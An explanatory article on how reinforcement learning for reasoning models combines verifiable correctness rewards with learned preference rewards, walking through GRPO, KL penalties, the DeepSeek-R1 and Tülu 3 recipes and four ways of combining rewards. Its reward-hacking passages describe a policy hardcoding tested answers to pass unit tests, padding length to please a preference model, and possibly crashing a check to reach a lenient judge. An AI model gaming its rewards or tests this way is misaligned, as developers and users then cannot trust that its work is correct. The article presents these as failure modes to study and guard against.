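# Combining verifiable correctness rewards with learned preference rewards in training reasoning models

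## How reasoning models are trained with rewards

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers teach this largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problems many times, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem, a short program can compute the reward by checking the final answer. No such program exists for a request to explain a concept or draft a letter, so developers use a second neural network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer.

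In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert credits OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) with the first successful large-scale use of checkable answers. He adds that such models still get a good deal of training on human preferences. A developer who wants to use both kinds of reward has to decide how to combine them in a training run, and that choice affects what the finished model is good at.

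A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. When researchers treat the model as a rule for choosing tokens, they call it the policy. A rollout is one complete response that the policy produces during training. In a reasoning model, the rollout contains a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, followed by the final answer.

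A rollout usually receives one reward, which comes at the end and applies to the whole rollout. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) identifies a persistent difficulty with such sparse rewards: a single number at the end doesn't show which tokens earned it.

### One update, step by step

Lambert writes the basic training update as a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change to the network's parameters that makes a given token more likely. The number measures how well things went, and the update makes the token more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

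The raw reward could serve as that number, but it makes training noisy. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected reward for that prompt, and call the result the advantage. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a value model, an extra network that predicts the reward and is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which avoids the extra computation by comparing each rollout with the policy's other attempts at the same prompt.

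Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. GRPO first samples a group of rollouts, here four. Two of them reach 77. The third forgets the number 2 and gets 75, and the fourth counts 1 as a prime and gets 78. A program compares each final answer with 77 and returns the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout *i*:

advantage(i) = (reward(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

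The mean is 0.5, so the correct rollouts stand 0.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean, is also 0.5. Dividing gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, and the same group then yields about 0.87 and −0.87.)

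Finally, the algorithm updates the policy by giving every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage. All the tokens in the two correct responses become somewhat more likely, including any mistakes that were later corrected, and all the tokens in the two wrong responses become somewhat less likely. GRPO also uses clipping, a method from PPO that limits the size of the update. With the common setting of 0.2, a token that had probability 0.01 at sampling time gets no further upward push from that batch once its probability reaches 0.012.

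Groups used in practice are larger than four. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 16 per question, with 32 questions at a time.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the units of a single reward. If the program gave 10 for a correct answer instead of 1, the advantages would be the same. They would also be the same with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the scheme in *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. When a developer adds several rewards together, however, their relative sizes matter a great deal.

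The division also makes the size of the push depend on how many rollouts succeeded:

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

GRPO reinforces a correct rollout much more strongly when it is the only correct one in its group than when there are two. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes this as a bias towards very easy and very hard prompts over those of medium difficulty. It proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement on a prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where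 *p* is the probability that the policy solves it. The weight is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 99% of the time, whereas Dr. GRPO weights every prompt equally. The bias may not be all bad, since Lambert points out that a model may have most to learn from a hard prompt with one correct rollout among many failures.

In the last row of the table, every rollout in the group has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The same is true of a group of four zeros. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these zero-variance prompts. They become more common as training succeeds, because the policy solves more of the prompts on every attempt, and each batch then carries less information. The *DAPO* recipe discards such prompts and keeps sampling until the batch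 is full of groups with mixed rewards. Adding this step raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the recipe's changes, but the researchers added this step last, so some of the gain may depend on the earlier changes.

### The penalty for drifting

Nothing in the update so far stops the policy from wandering a long way from the model it started as, if that is where the reward leads. The usual restraint is a penalty on its distance from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, and with the penalty in place the training goal becomes:

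average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

To compute the KL, one takes text that the policy has written and, for each token, calculates the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, that token contributes the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A token with the same probability under both models contributes nothing. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that the policy could move a long way in stages. PPO setups for language models traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term, so it doesn't change the advantages in the table.

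Most systems that train on human preferences still used a KL penalty in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but many that train on checkable answers have dropped it. *DAPO* omits it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The penalty matters more for preference rewards because a learned preference model was trained on a limited range of text and has to extrapolate more as the policy drifts further. A program that compares an answer with the correct one works equally well on any text.

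Drift can still do harm even when the reward is reliable. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that when the Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 3 models on school mathematics with checkable answers, a weaker penalty on drift usually went with lower average scores across a broad set of tests, though one set of runs showed the opposite. I read these results as showing only that a correctness reward protects what it measures, while other abilities can slip.

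### Two sources of reward

GRPO works with any number that can rank the rollouts in a group, and developers get that number in two main ways.

A verifier is a program that checks whether a response is correct. For mathematics, developers typically ask the model to put its final answer in a marked box, so that the verifier can find it with a simple text search and compare it with the known answer. For code, the verifier runs the model's program against unit tests, which check that a given input produces a given output. The reward is usually 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise, although some setups give partial credit for each test. *Tulu 3* named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Lambert, one of the *Tulu 3* researchers, recalls that they first meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They dropped that name because many tasks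 have no single true answer. For example, many different programs can pass the same tests.

A preference model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, which is higher for responses that people would like better. Training a language model on these scores is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually build the preference model from a language model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs a score. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the response that a person, or another model standing in for a person, chose.

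A pair says which response is better but not by how much, so something has to turn comparisons into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert derives as follows. Give every response a hidden positive strength, and let the chance that one response beats another be its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score turns this into:

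P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training then minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

The loss is small when the preference model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the chosen response well below. For example, the loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

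The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would change none of the probabilities. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and doesn't mean "correct". This suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway. *DeepSeekMath* first presented GRPO with a learned reward model, and noted that comparing answers within a group fits well with a reward model trained on comparisons.

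### Reward hacking

Both reward sources only approximate what developers want. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve its intended purpose. The model does not have to intend this. If some rollouts happen to exploit a gap in the measurement, they get positive advantages like any other successful rollout, and the update makes them more common.

A verifier can reward an incorrect program. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, and the verifier runs three unit tests, which check that the function returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. A function that only stores those three answers would pass all the tests and earn the full reward, even though it fails on every other input.

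Length is a familiar example of how a policy can exploit a preference model. Lambert notes that responses in early RLHF systems grew longer on average, with only marginal gains in preference rankings. If longer answers win slightly more often in the training pairs, the preference model can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality, and the policy can then raise its score by padding its answers.

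Researchers generally consider learned reward models easier to exploit than verifiers. *DAPO* gives this as the reason for using a rule to check answers, and Lambert considers training on mathematics and code fairly robust to the problem. However, *Tulu 3* reports that its models also over-optimized a verifier, on prompts that set checkable constraints on the response.

### Why developers want both

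Even if verifiers are harder to exploit, reasoning models are also trained on preferences, mainly because verifiers can't score much of what people ask of a chatbot. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. A good answer has to be accurate, complete and clear, and no program can match it against a stored solution.

Even where a verifier exists, it checks only a small part of the response. In the prime number example, it checks that the answer is 77. A rollout that reaches 77 through pages of garbled working earns the same reward as one that a pupil could follow, so the correctness reward does not steer the policy toward the clearer one. It also does not measure tone or tact.

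A preference model can score any response to any prompt, and its score can reflect all of these qualities, but it doesn't reliably reflect whether the answer is right. Pan and colleagues judge RLHF effective for broad qualities such as helpfulness but ill-suited to multi-step reasoning, which requires more than coherent text. If the rollout that counted 1 as a prime and answered 78 sets out its steps neatly and explains them well, a preference model may well score it above a messy response that ends in 77, even though the verifier would rank the messy response higher.

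## The rewards used in DeepSeek-R1 and Tülu 3

Developers rarely publish everything that went into a finished model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) noted that, as of November 2024, no developer had released the post-training data for any of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. Two groups have described their recipes in enough detail for a reader to follow each reward. The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of general chat models, in November 2024. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature* that September. Both recipes combine correctness rewards with preferences, but at different points.

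### R1-Zero and its rule-based reward

DeepSeek first trained a simpler model, R1-Zero, using only rewards that a program can compute. It applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to continue text. The researchers skipped the usual first step, supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. They prompted the model only to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another.

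The reward had two terms with equal weight:

rule reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy reward in DeepSeek-R1 is a correctness reward, based on matching answers in mathematics and running test cases in programming. The format reward is given when the model puts its reasoning inside the designated tags. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning prompts because their correctness is hard to determine.

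The researchers used no neural reward model to score final answers or individual steps on reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the models to prevent this would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the training.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model was much weaker at things the reward didn't measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and general questions.

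### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four training stages, and preference rewards appear only in the last of them.

The team first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked examples, which it calls cold-start data. To make them, it sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct answer and a readable layout. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, then rewrote the reasoning in a more conversational, first-person style. The resulting model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, but its AIME accuracy was only 59.0%, which the team attributed to the small size of the cold-start set.

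The next stage was reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, including a new one for keeping to a single language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The language reward is the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so 900 out of 1,000 gives a reward of 0.9. DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward, even though it had measured a slight loss of performance from the language reward on a smaller model. AIME accuracy recovered to 74.0%.

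DeepSeek then used the improved model to produce data for another round of fine-tuning. It sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones, a method called rejection sampling. Where no rule could check the answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared the response with a reference answer. The team also discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the team added about 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks.

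A response had to be both correct and readable to pass this filter, whereas a sum of rewards could give a readable wrong answer partial credit. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the filtered examples instead of continuing from the latest model, so what that model had learned in the earlier reinforcement learning stage carried over only through the text it had written.

### The equations for the last stage

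The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, this time on both reasoning prompts and general ones. *DeepSeek-R1* gives its reward in three equations:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

reasoning reward = rule reward

general reward = preference-model reward + format reward

According to the accompanying description, these equations cover a whole batch of prompts, and the type of prompt determines which terms apply. Reasoning prompts follow the R1-Zero method, while learned models score the responses to general prompts. A correct solution to a mathematics problem therefore earns an accuracy reward but no score for helpfulness. Adding every term for a single response would also count the format reward twice, once in the rule reward and once in the general reward, which suggests that the terms aren't meant to be combined that way.

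DeepSeek also assigned each general prompt to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, each with its own model. The rewards therefore work out as follows:

| Type of prompt | Main reward | Text that the main reward covers | Added to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, science, logic | Accuracy, by rule | Final answer or program | Format, language |
| General, helpfulness set | Helpfulness model | Final summary only | Format, language |
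| General, safety set | Safety model | Whole response, including the chain of thought | Format, language |

GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt, so it never compares an attempt at a geometry problem with a poem. The accuracy reward and the helpfulness score can therefore have quite different scales without one dominating the other when GRPO computes advantages. They still affect each other indirectly, since training on both kinds of prompt updates the same network.

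The scales do matter within a general prompt, where the preference score is added to the format and language rewards with no coefficients to balance them. The language reward lies between 0 and 1, but *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't report the range of the helpfulness scores. If those scores typically differ by 5 points within a group, a few stray words in Chinese hardly matter, but if they differ by 0.1, the language reward could decide which response scores highest.

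### The helpfulness and safety models

The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning prompts. DeepSeek-V3 supplied the preferences, using a judging prompt from ArenaHard, a benchmark for chat models. The judge is instructed to write its own answer first, then compare the two responses with it and choose one of five verdicts, which range from one response being significantly better to the other being significantly better, with a tie in the middle.

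A model judge may favour whichever response it reads first, so DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the order assigned at random. DeepSeek then averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which removed close calls. It also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses comparable across the dataset, so that the preference model could not learn to prefer answers just because they were longer. The preference model has R1's architecture plus a scoring layer.

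The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, which follows the chain of thought. DeepSeek wanted to judge how useful the answer was to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. The separation is only partial because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A high-scoring summary therefore also makes the preceding reasoning more likely, even though the helpfulness model never received that reasoning.

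DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts, each with a model-written response labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its guidelines, so the model learned to classify single responses rather than compare pairs. It scored both the chain of thought and the summary because harmful content can appear in either.

### What the last stage changed

The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and general prompts and preference rewards were used only in the final 400. DeepSeek had 78,000 general prompts, 66,000 for helpfulness and 12,000 for safety. If it kept the batch size of 32 questions from the earlier reinforcement learning stage, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, including reasoning questions. In that case, the learned reward models scored responses to at most about a sixth of the general prompts.

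DeepSeek kept the run short because it found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, with the reward rising while performance on programming problems fell. The team relied on supervised data for tasks without a reliable reward and ran reinforcement learning on them for only hundreds of steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

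The table below gives a selection of the test results reported in *DeepSeek-R1*. R1-Zero is a separate model trained from the same base, and the other columns show R1 after each of its four stages.

| Test | R1-Zero | Cold-start fine-tuning | First RL stage | Second fine-tuning | Second RL stage (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
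| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (coding) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (coding) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

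The last stage helped most on the two chat tests, in which a judge model compares the system's answers with those of another model. R1 gained 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 16.7 on ArenaHard. Mathematics scores improved only slightly. The researchers call the coding gains marginal too, which is fair for LiveCodeBench but understates the 283-point rise in the Codeforces rating. A few scores fell, including the score on a test of factual questions in Chinese, which went from 66.9 to 63.7.

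These results don't isolate the effect of the preference rewards. Between the last two columns, the model trained for 1,300 steps on rule-based rewards alone, then 400 steps on a mix of rule-based and preference rewards, and DeepSeek reports no scores from the point where the preference rewards were added. The mixed steps probably account for most of the improvement in chat, because when DeepSeek trained on rule-based rewards in the earlier stage, AlpacaEval rose by only 5.7 points and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. By similar reasoning, much of the coding gain may have come from the 1,300 rule-only steps, but that is a guess.

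The chat scores also call for some caution, because the training reward resembled the tests. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness pairs using ArenaHard's judging prompt, and both the helpfulness model and the benchmark judge scored only the final summary. The benchmark judge was a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, but R1 may still have learned to write what judges of this kind score highly. R1 also did well with human voters, sharing first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking on 24 January 2025. Those votes reflect the whole training recipe, though, not just its last 400 steps.

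The final R1 scored well below R1-Zero on two reasoning tests, with 78.8 against 88.1 on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad for school students, and 71.5 against 75.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Guo and colleagues mark R1-Zero's scores on both tests as statistically significant. The preference rewards are unlikely to have caused these gaps, because R1 was already behind after cold-start fine-tuning, before any preference model had scored a rollout, and its scores on both tests rose at every later stage.

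### Tülu 3 starts with preferences

The Allen Institute built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The Tülu 3 models write out steps, but they are not reasoning models in R1's sense. Their responses in the correctness stage were limited to 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 or more for DeepSeek's models. Tülu 3's training recipe is relevant here because it keeps preference training and correctness rewards in separate stages.

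After supervised fine-tuning on about 940,000 prompts, the researchers collected preference data. For each prompt, they typically gathered responses from four models, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They labeled the response with the highest average rating as chosen and a random lower-rated response as rejected. This produced about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model. The preferences again came from a model rather than people. The choice of judge seems to have made little difference, since models trained on labels from five different judges had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

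The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one without using a separate preference model or sampling any rollouts. DPO has the same loss as Bradley–Terry training, but the policy's own probabilities supply the score. In the variant used for Tülu 3, the score of a response is:

score = (β / number of tokens) × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference)

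The reference model is the model before DPO, so every score starts at zero and the loss starts at about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log probability of a 100-token chosen response by 4 and lowers that of a 200-token rejected response by 8. With β set to 5, as in Tülu 3, the scores are 0.2 and −0.2, and the loss falls to about 0.51. Dividing by the number of tokens helps offset the tendency of people and model judges to prefer longer answers.

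Lambert and colleagues chose DPO over PPO partly because it needed less compute. For comparison, they trained a preference model and optimized against it with PPO. The average results were similar to those of DPO or slightly lower, and a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took 4 hours on one. They made little effort to tune PPO, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO is better in general.

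### Tülu 3's correctness stage

Tülu 3's last stage, RLVR, used PPO with a reward of 10 for a response that passed the verifier and 0 for one that failed. The researchers chose 10 after pilot experiments and didn't tune it further. The size of the reward matters, unlike in GRPO, because PPO subtracts the KL penalty from it. With the final 8B model's penalty coefficient of 0.05, a response with a measured KL of 20 would lose 1 point, a tenth of the reward for being correct.

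The reward also included an auxiliary penalty of 10 points for responses that hit the length limit before the model had finished, to teach it to complete its answers.

Half of the 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems, with 7,473 primary-school word problems from the GSM8K training set and 7,500 competition problems from MATH. The other 14,973 asked for a response that met a checkable constraint, such as having exactly three paragraphs. The verifier checks only the constraint, so a nonsensical response would pass if it had three paragraphs.

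Preference data enters this stage through PPO's value model, which supplies the baseline. Lambert and colleagues initialized the value model from a preference model trained on the 8B preference pairs. In their experiments, starting from a general preference model worked better than starting from the DPO policy, both on GSM8K and on average across all their tests. The preference data thus affects the early baselines, and through them the size of each update. It adds nothing to the reward, so a wrong answer gets 0 however well it reads. The team also tried adding preference scores to the verifier's reward, and advised against it.

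The 8B model's results after each training stage were:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR (final model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
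| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

RLVR improved performance on the kinds of tasks it rewarded, raising GSM8K by 3.3 points, MATH by 1.7 and IFEval by 1.3. These tests are close to the training tasks, since the math prompts came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and the constraints came from IFEval's list. Tülu 3 also chose the final 8B checkpoint for its performance on MATH and IFEval, which may slightly overstate those two gains.

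The losses were mostly small, apart from safety, which fell by 1.7 points. The biggest drop within the safety average was from 69.7 to 62.0 on Do-Anything-Now, a set of prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Some other 8B runs scored as high as 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, but the team didn't choose those models because they tended to do worse elsewhere.

DPO raised the 8B model's mathematics scores more than RLVR did. DPO added 8.1 points on GSM8K and 10.5 on MATH. So preference training can improve correctness, at least when the judge rates truthfulness and the model still has much room to improve. But DPO also lowered the safety score by 5.9 points and the HumanEval score by 2.3.

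The results for the larger models are less regular. At 70 billion parameters, RLVR hardly changed the scores. GSM8K stayed at 93.5, MATH went from 62.3 to 63.0 and safety from 89.0 to 88.3. The policy also drifted very little from its starting point, probably because of a low learning rate. At 405 billion parameters, DPO lowered MATH from 63.4 to 59.9 and RLVR then raised it to 67.3. Safety also rose by 1.2 points during RLVR, so a correctness stage does not always make a model less safe.

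### Together or in sequence

DeepSeek-R1 adds preference rewards at the end of training, in the same stage as its correctness rewards. Tülu 3 finishes preference training before the correctness reward begins, so no reward measures whether the model is still helpful or safe while it trains on mathematics and constraints. The only part of the training objective that protects the earlier learning is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the DPO model. The researchers also tested checkpoints during training, but this only let them reject a model after it had got worse. By contrast, the reward in the last 400 steps of R1's training covers helpfulness and safety on general prompts and correctness on reasoning prompts.

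In DeepSeek's approach, the policy can exploit the preference models for as long as they supply a reward, but DeepSeek kept that period short. Tülu 3 avoids this problem during reinforcement learning by never using a preference score as a reward.

Even in R1's mixed stage, no response receives both a correctness reward and a preference score. The helpfulness model does not reward a mathematics solution for a clear explanation, and no verifier checks the facts in an answer to a general question.

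## Four ways to use two rewards in one training run

Developers can combine the two rewards in four basic ways, and some published recipes use more than one. For example, the type of prompt determined the reward in DeepSeek-R1's last stage, while Tülu 3 finished preference training before it was trained on correctness. A developer can also give both rewards to the same response.

In **routing**, each response receives only one of the two rewards, and the type of prompt determines which. For example, the verifier scores answers to mathematics problems, and the preference model scores poems.

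In **summing**, one response receives both rewards, and training uses their weighted total:

reward = correctness + w × preference score

The weight w sets how much one point of preference is worth relative to a correct answer.

In **gating**, the second reward counts only if the response satisfies the first. With correctness as the gate, a simple version is:

reward = correctness × (1 + w × preference score)

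A wrong answer has a correctness reward of 0, so its total is 0 however much the preference model likes it.

In **sequencing**, the policy trains on one reward for a whole stage and on the other in a later stage.

### One problem under each arrangement

Take the sum of the prime numbers below 20 again, with a correct response that is just "77" and the neatly explained wrong one that ends in 78. Suppose the preference model scores the curt response 0.2 and the polished one 0.9. The rewards are then:

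| Arrangement | Curt "77" | Polished "78" | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to the verifier | 1 | 0 | 77 |
| Summing, w = 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 77 |
| Summing, w = 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 78 |
| Gating, w = 2 | 1.4 | 0 | 77 |
| Sequencing, correctness stage | 1 | 0 | 77 |
| Sequencing, preference stage | 0.2 | 0.9 | 78 |

If these two rollouts make up the whole group, GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of 1 and the other −1, regardless of the gap between their scores.

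When the two rewards are summed, which answer ranks higher depends on the weight w. The correct answer gets the higher total as long as w times the gap in preference scores is less than 1. Here the gap is 0.7, so w has to stay below about 1.43. But scores from a Bradley–Terry preference model have no fixed range, and if the gap were 5, w would have to stay below 0.2. Passing each score through the function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so the gap is always less than 1 and any weight up to 1 keeps the correct answer ahead.

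Gating favours the correct answer at any positive weight, as long as preference scores can't be negative. If the correct but curt response has a preference score of −2 and the weight is 1, its total reward is −1, which is lower than the wrong answer's 0.

Training on the two rewards in sequence does not always favour the same answer. If the preference stage includes mathematics problems, the correctness stage pushes the policy towards 77 and the preference stage then pushes it towards 78. The result depends on the order and length of the stages and on any penalty on drift. If the preference stage uses only chat prompts, neither answer is scored in that stage.

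A third response might reach 77 and explain it clearly. Routing scores it the same as the bare "77". Summing and gating both score it higher, which is the main reason to give one response both rewards.

### How each arrangement can fail

With routing, mathematics problems don't receive a preference score, but both rewards still update the same network. If the preference model gives higher scores to long, confident summaries, training on chat prompts makes such summaries more likely, and the policy may start writing them for mathematics too. The verifier's score discourages these summaries only if they lead to fewer correct answers. A wrong answer already scores 0, so stating it with more confidence does not lower its reward.

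There is some evidence that domains interact in a mixed run. The Allen Institute for AI trained a base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction-following and chat together. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model improved in each domain, but less than when the institute trained on that domain alone. A mixed run may make fewer updates on each domain, so this result doesn't prove that the rewards conflicted.

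Reward scales can also matter under routing. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the scale of each reward, but the advantage formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the mean. With that formula, verifier rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. Judge scores of 8, 8, 4 and 4 on a chat prompt would give 2 and −2, so the chat responses would have four times the weight in updates to the shared network.

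*AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system for training agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Its router uses information attached to each task to choose between rules, a judge with a list of criteria, or both, and the system converts every result to 0 or 1 so that the scales match. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the response instead. This prevents a technical fault from removing the reward, but a policy could in principle learn to crash the check to get a more lenient judge.

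With summing, the policy can gain by trading one reward for the other. *AutoRule* (2025) adds two terms with no weights at all:

reward = share of rules satisfied + preference score − KL penalty

A language model decides whether the response satisfies each rule, so the first term lies between 0 and 1. The preference score is unbounded, so its spread determines how much the rules count.

*CogEvol* (2026), a paper on generating teaching materials, scores both terms of its slide reward from 0 to 5. A vision-language model, which can judge an image of the slide, supplies 60% of the total, and layout rules supply 40%. One extra point from the judge adds 0.6 to the total, so the policy still gains reward overall if it loses less than 1.5 points on layout in exchange.

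A small weight limits how much the policy can gain this way. *StraTA* (2026) trains agents partly on their own judgments of whether each step was sound, but gives these judgments a small weight so that they refine the outcome reward without overriding it. The researchers checked the judgments with GPT-5.5 and found that the accuracy of the judgments rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps.

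With gating, both rewards depend on the verifier. The Fibonacci function that stores only the three tested answers would pass the verifier and could also receive a preference reward. A correct answer in a form the verifier doesn't recognize would lose both rewards. If every rollout in a group fails the gate, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

*Mags-RL* (2026), which trains a model to zoom in on parts of an image, eases the second of these problems by giving partial credit. An answer that matches the stored one earns 1. An answer that doesn't match earns 0.5 if a GPT judge scores it at least 0.7. Both kinds of answer earn 0 if the format is wrong.

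*BaseReward* (2025) reverses the gate. A response that matches the stored answer earns 1, and any other response earns its preference score, squeezed between 0 and 1 by σ. This gives the policy something to learn from when every answer in a group is wrong. In tests on models that handle images, this scheme consistently improved results more than either reward alone. However, it doesn't reward clarity among correct answers, because they all earn exactly 1. A polished wrong answer with a preference score of 3 would also earn 0.95, almost as much as a correct one.

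Developers sometimes put a gate in front of a judge to prevent a particular exploit. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports early runs that rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model only for avoiding unsupported statements. Within a few training steps the responses became much shorter, because saying less was the safest way to avoid such statements. The researchers' gate gives a fixed penalty, without calling the judge, to any response whose answer is too short to assess or that lacks the tag closing its reasoning.

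Training on one reward after the other fails when the later stage undoes what the policy learned earlier, which the later reward may not cover. *GLM-5* (2026), a model report from the Chinese company Z.ai, warns that optimizing for different goals one after another can steadily erode earlier abilities.

### Recipes published since DeepSeek-R1 and Tülu 3

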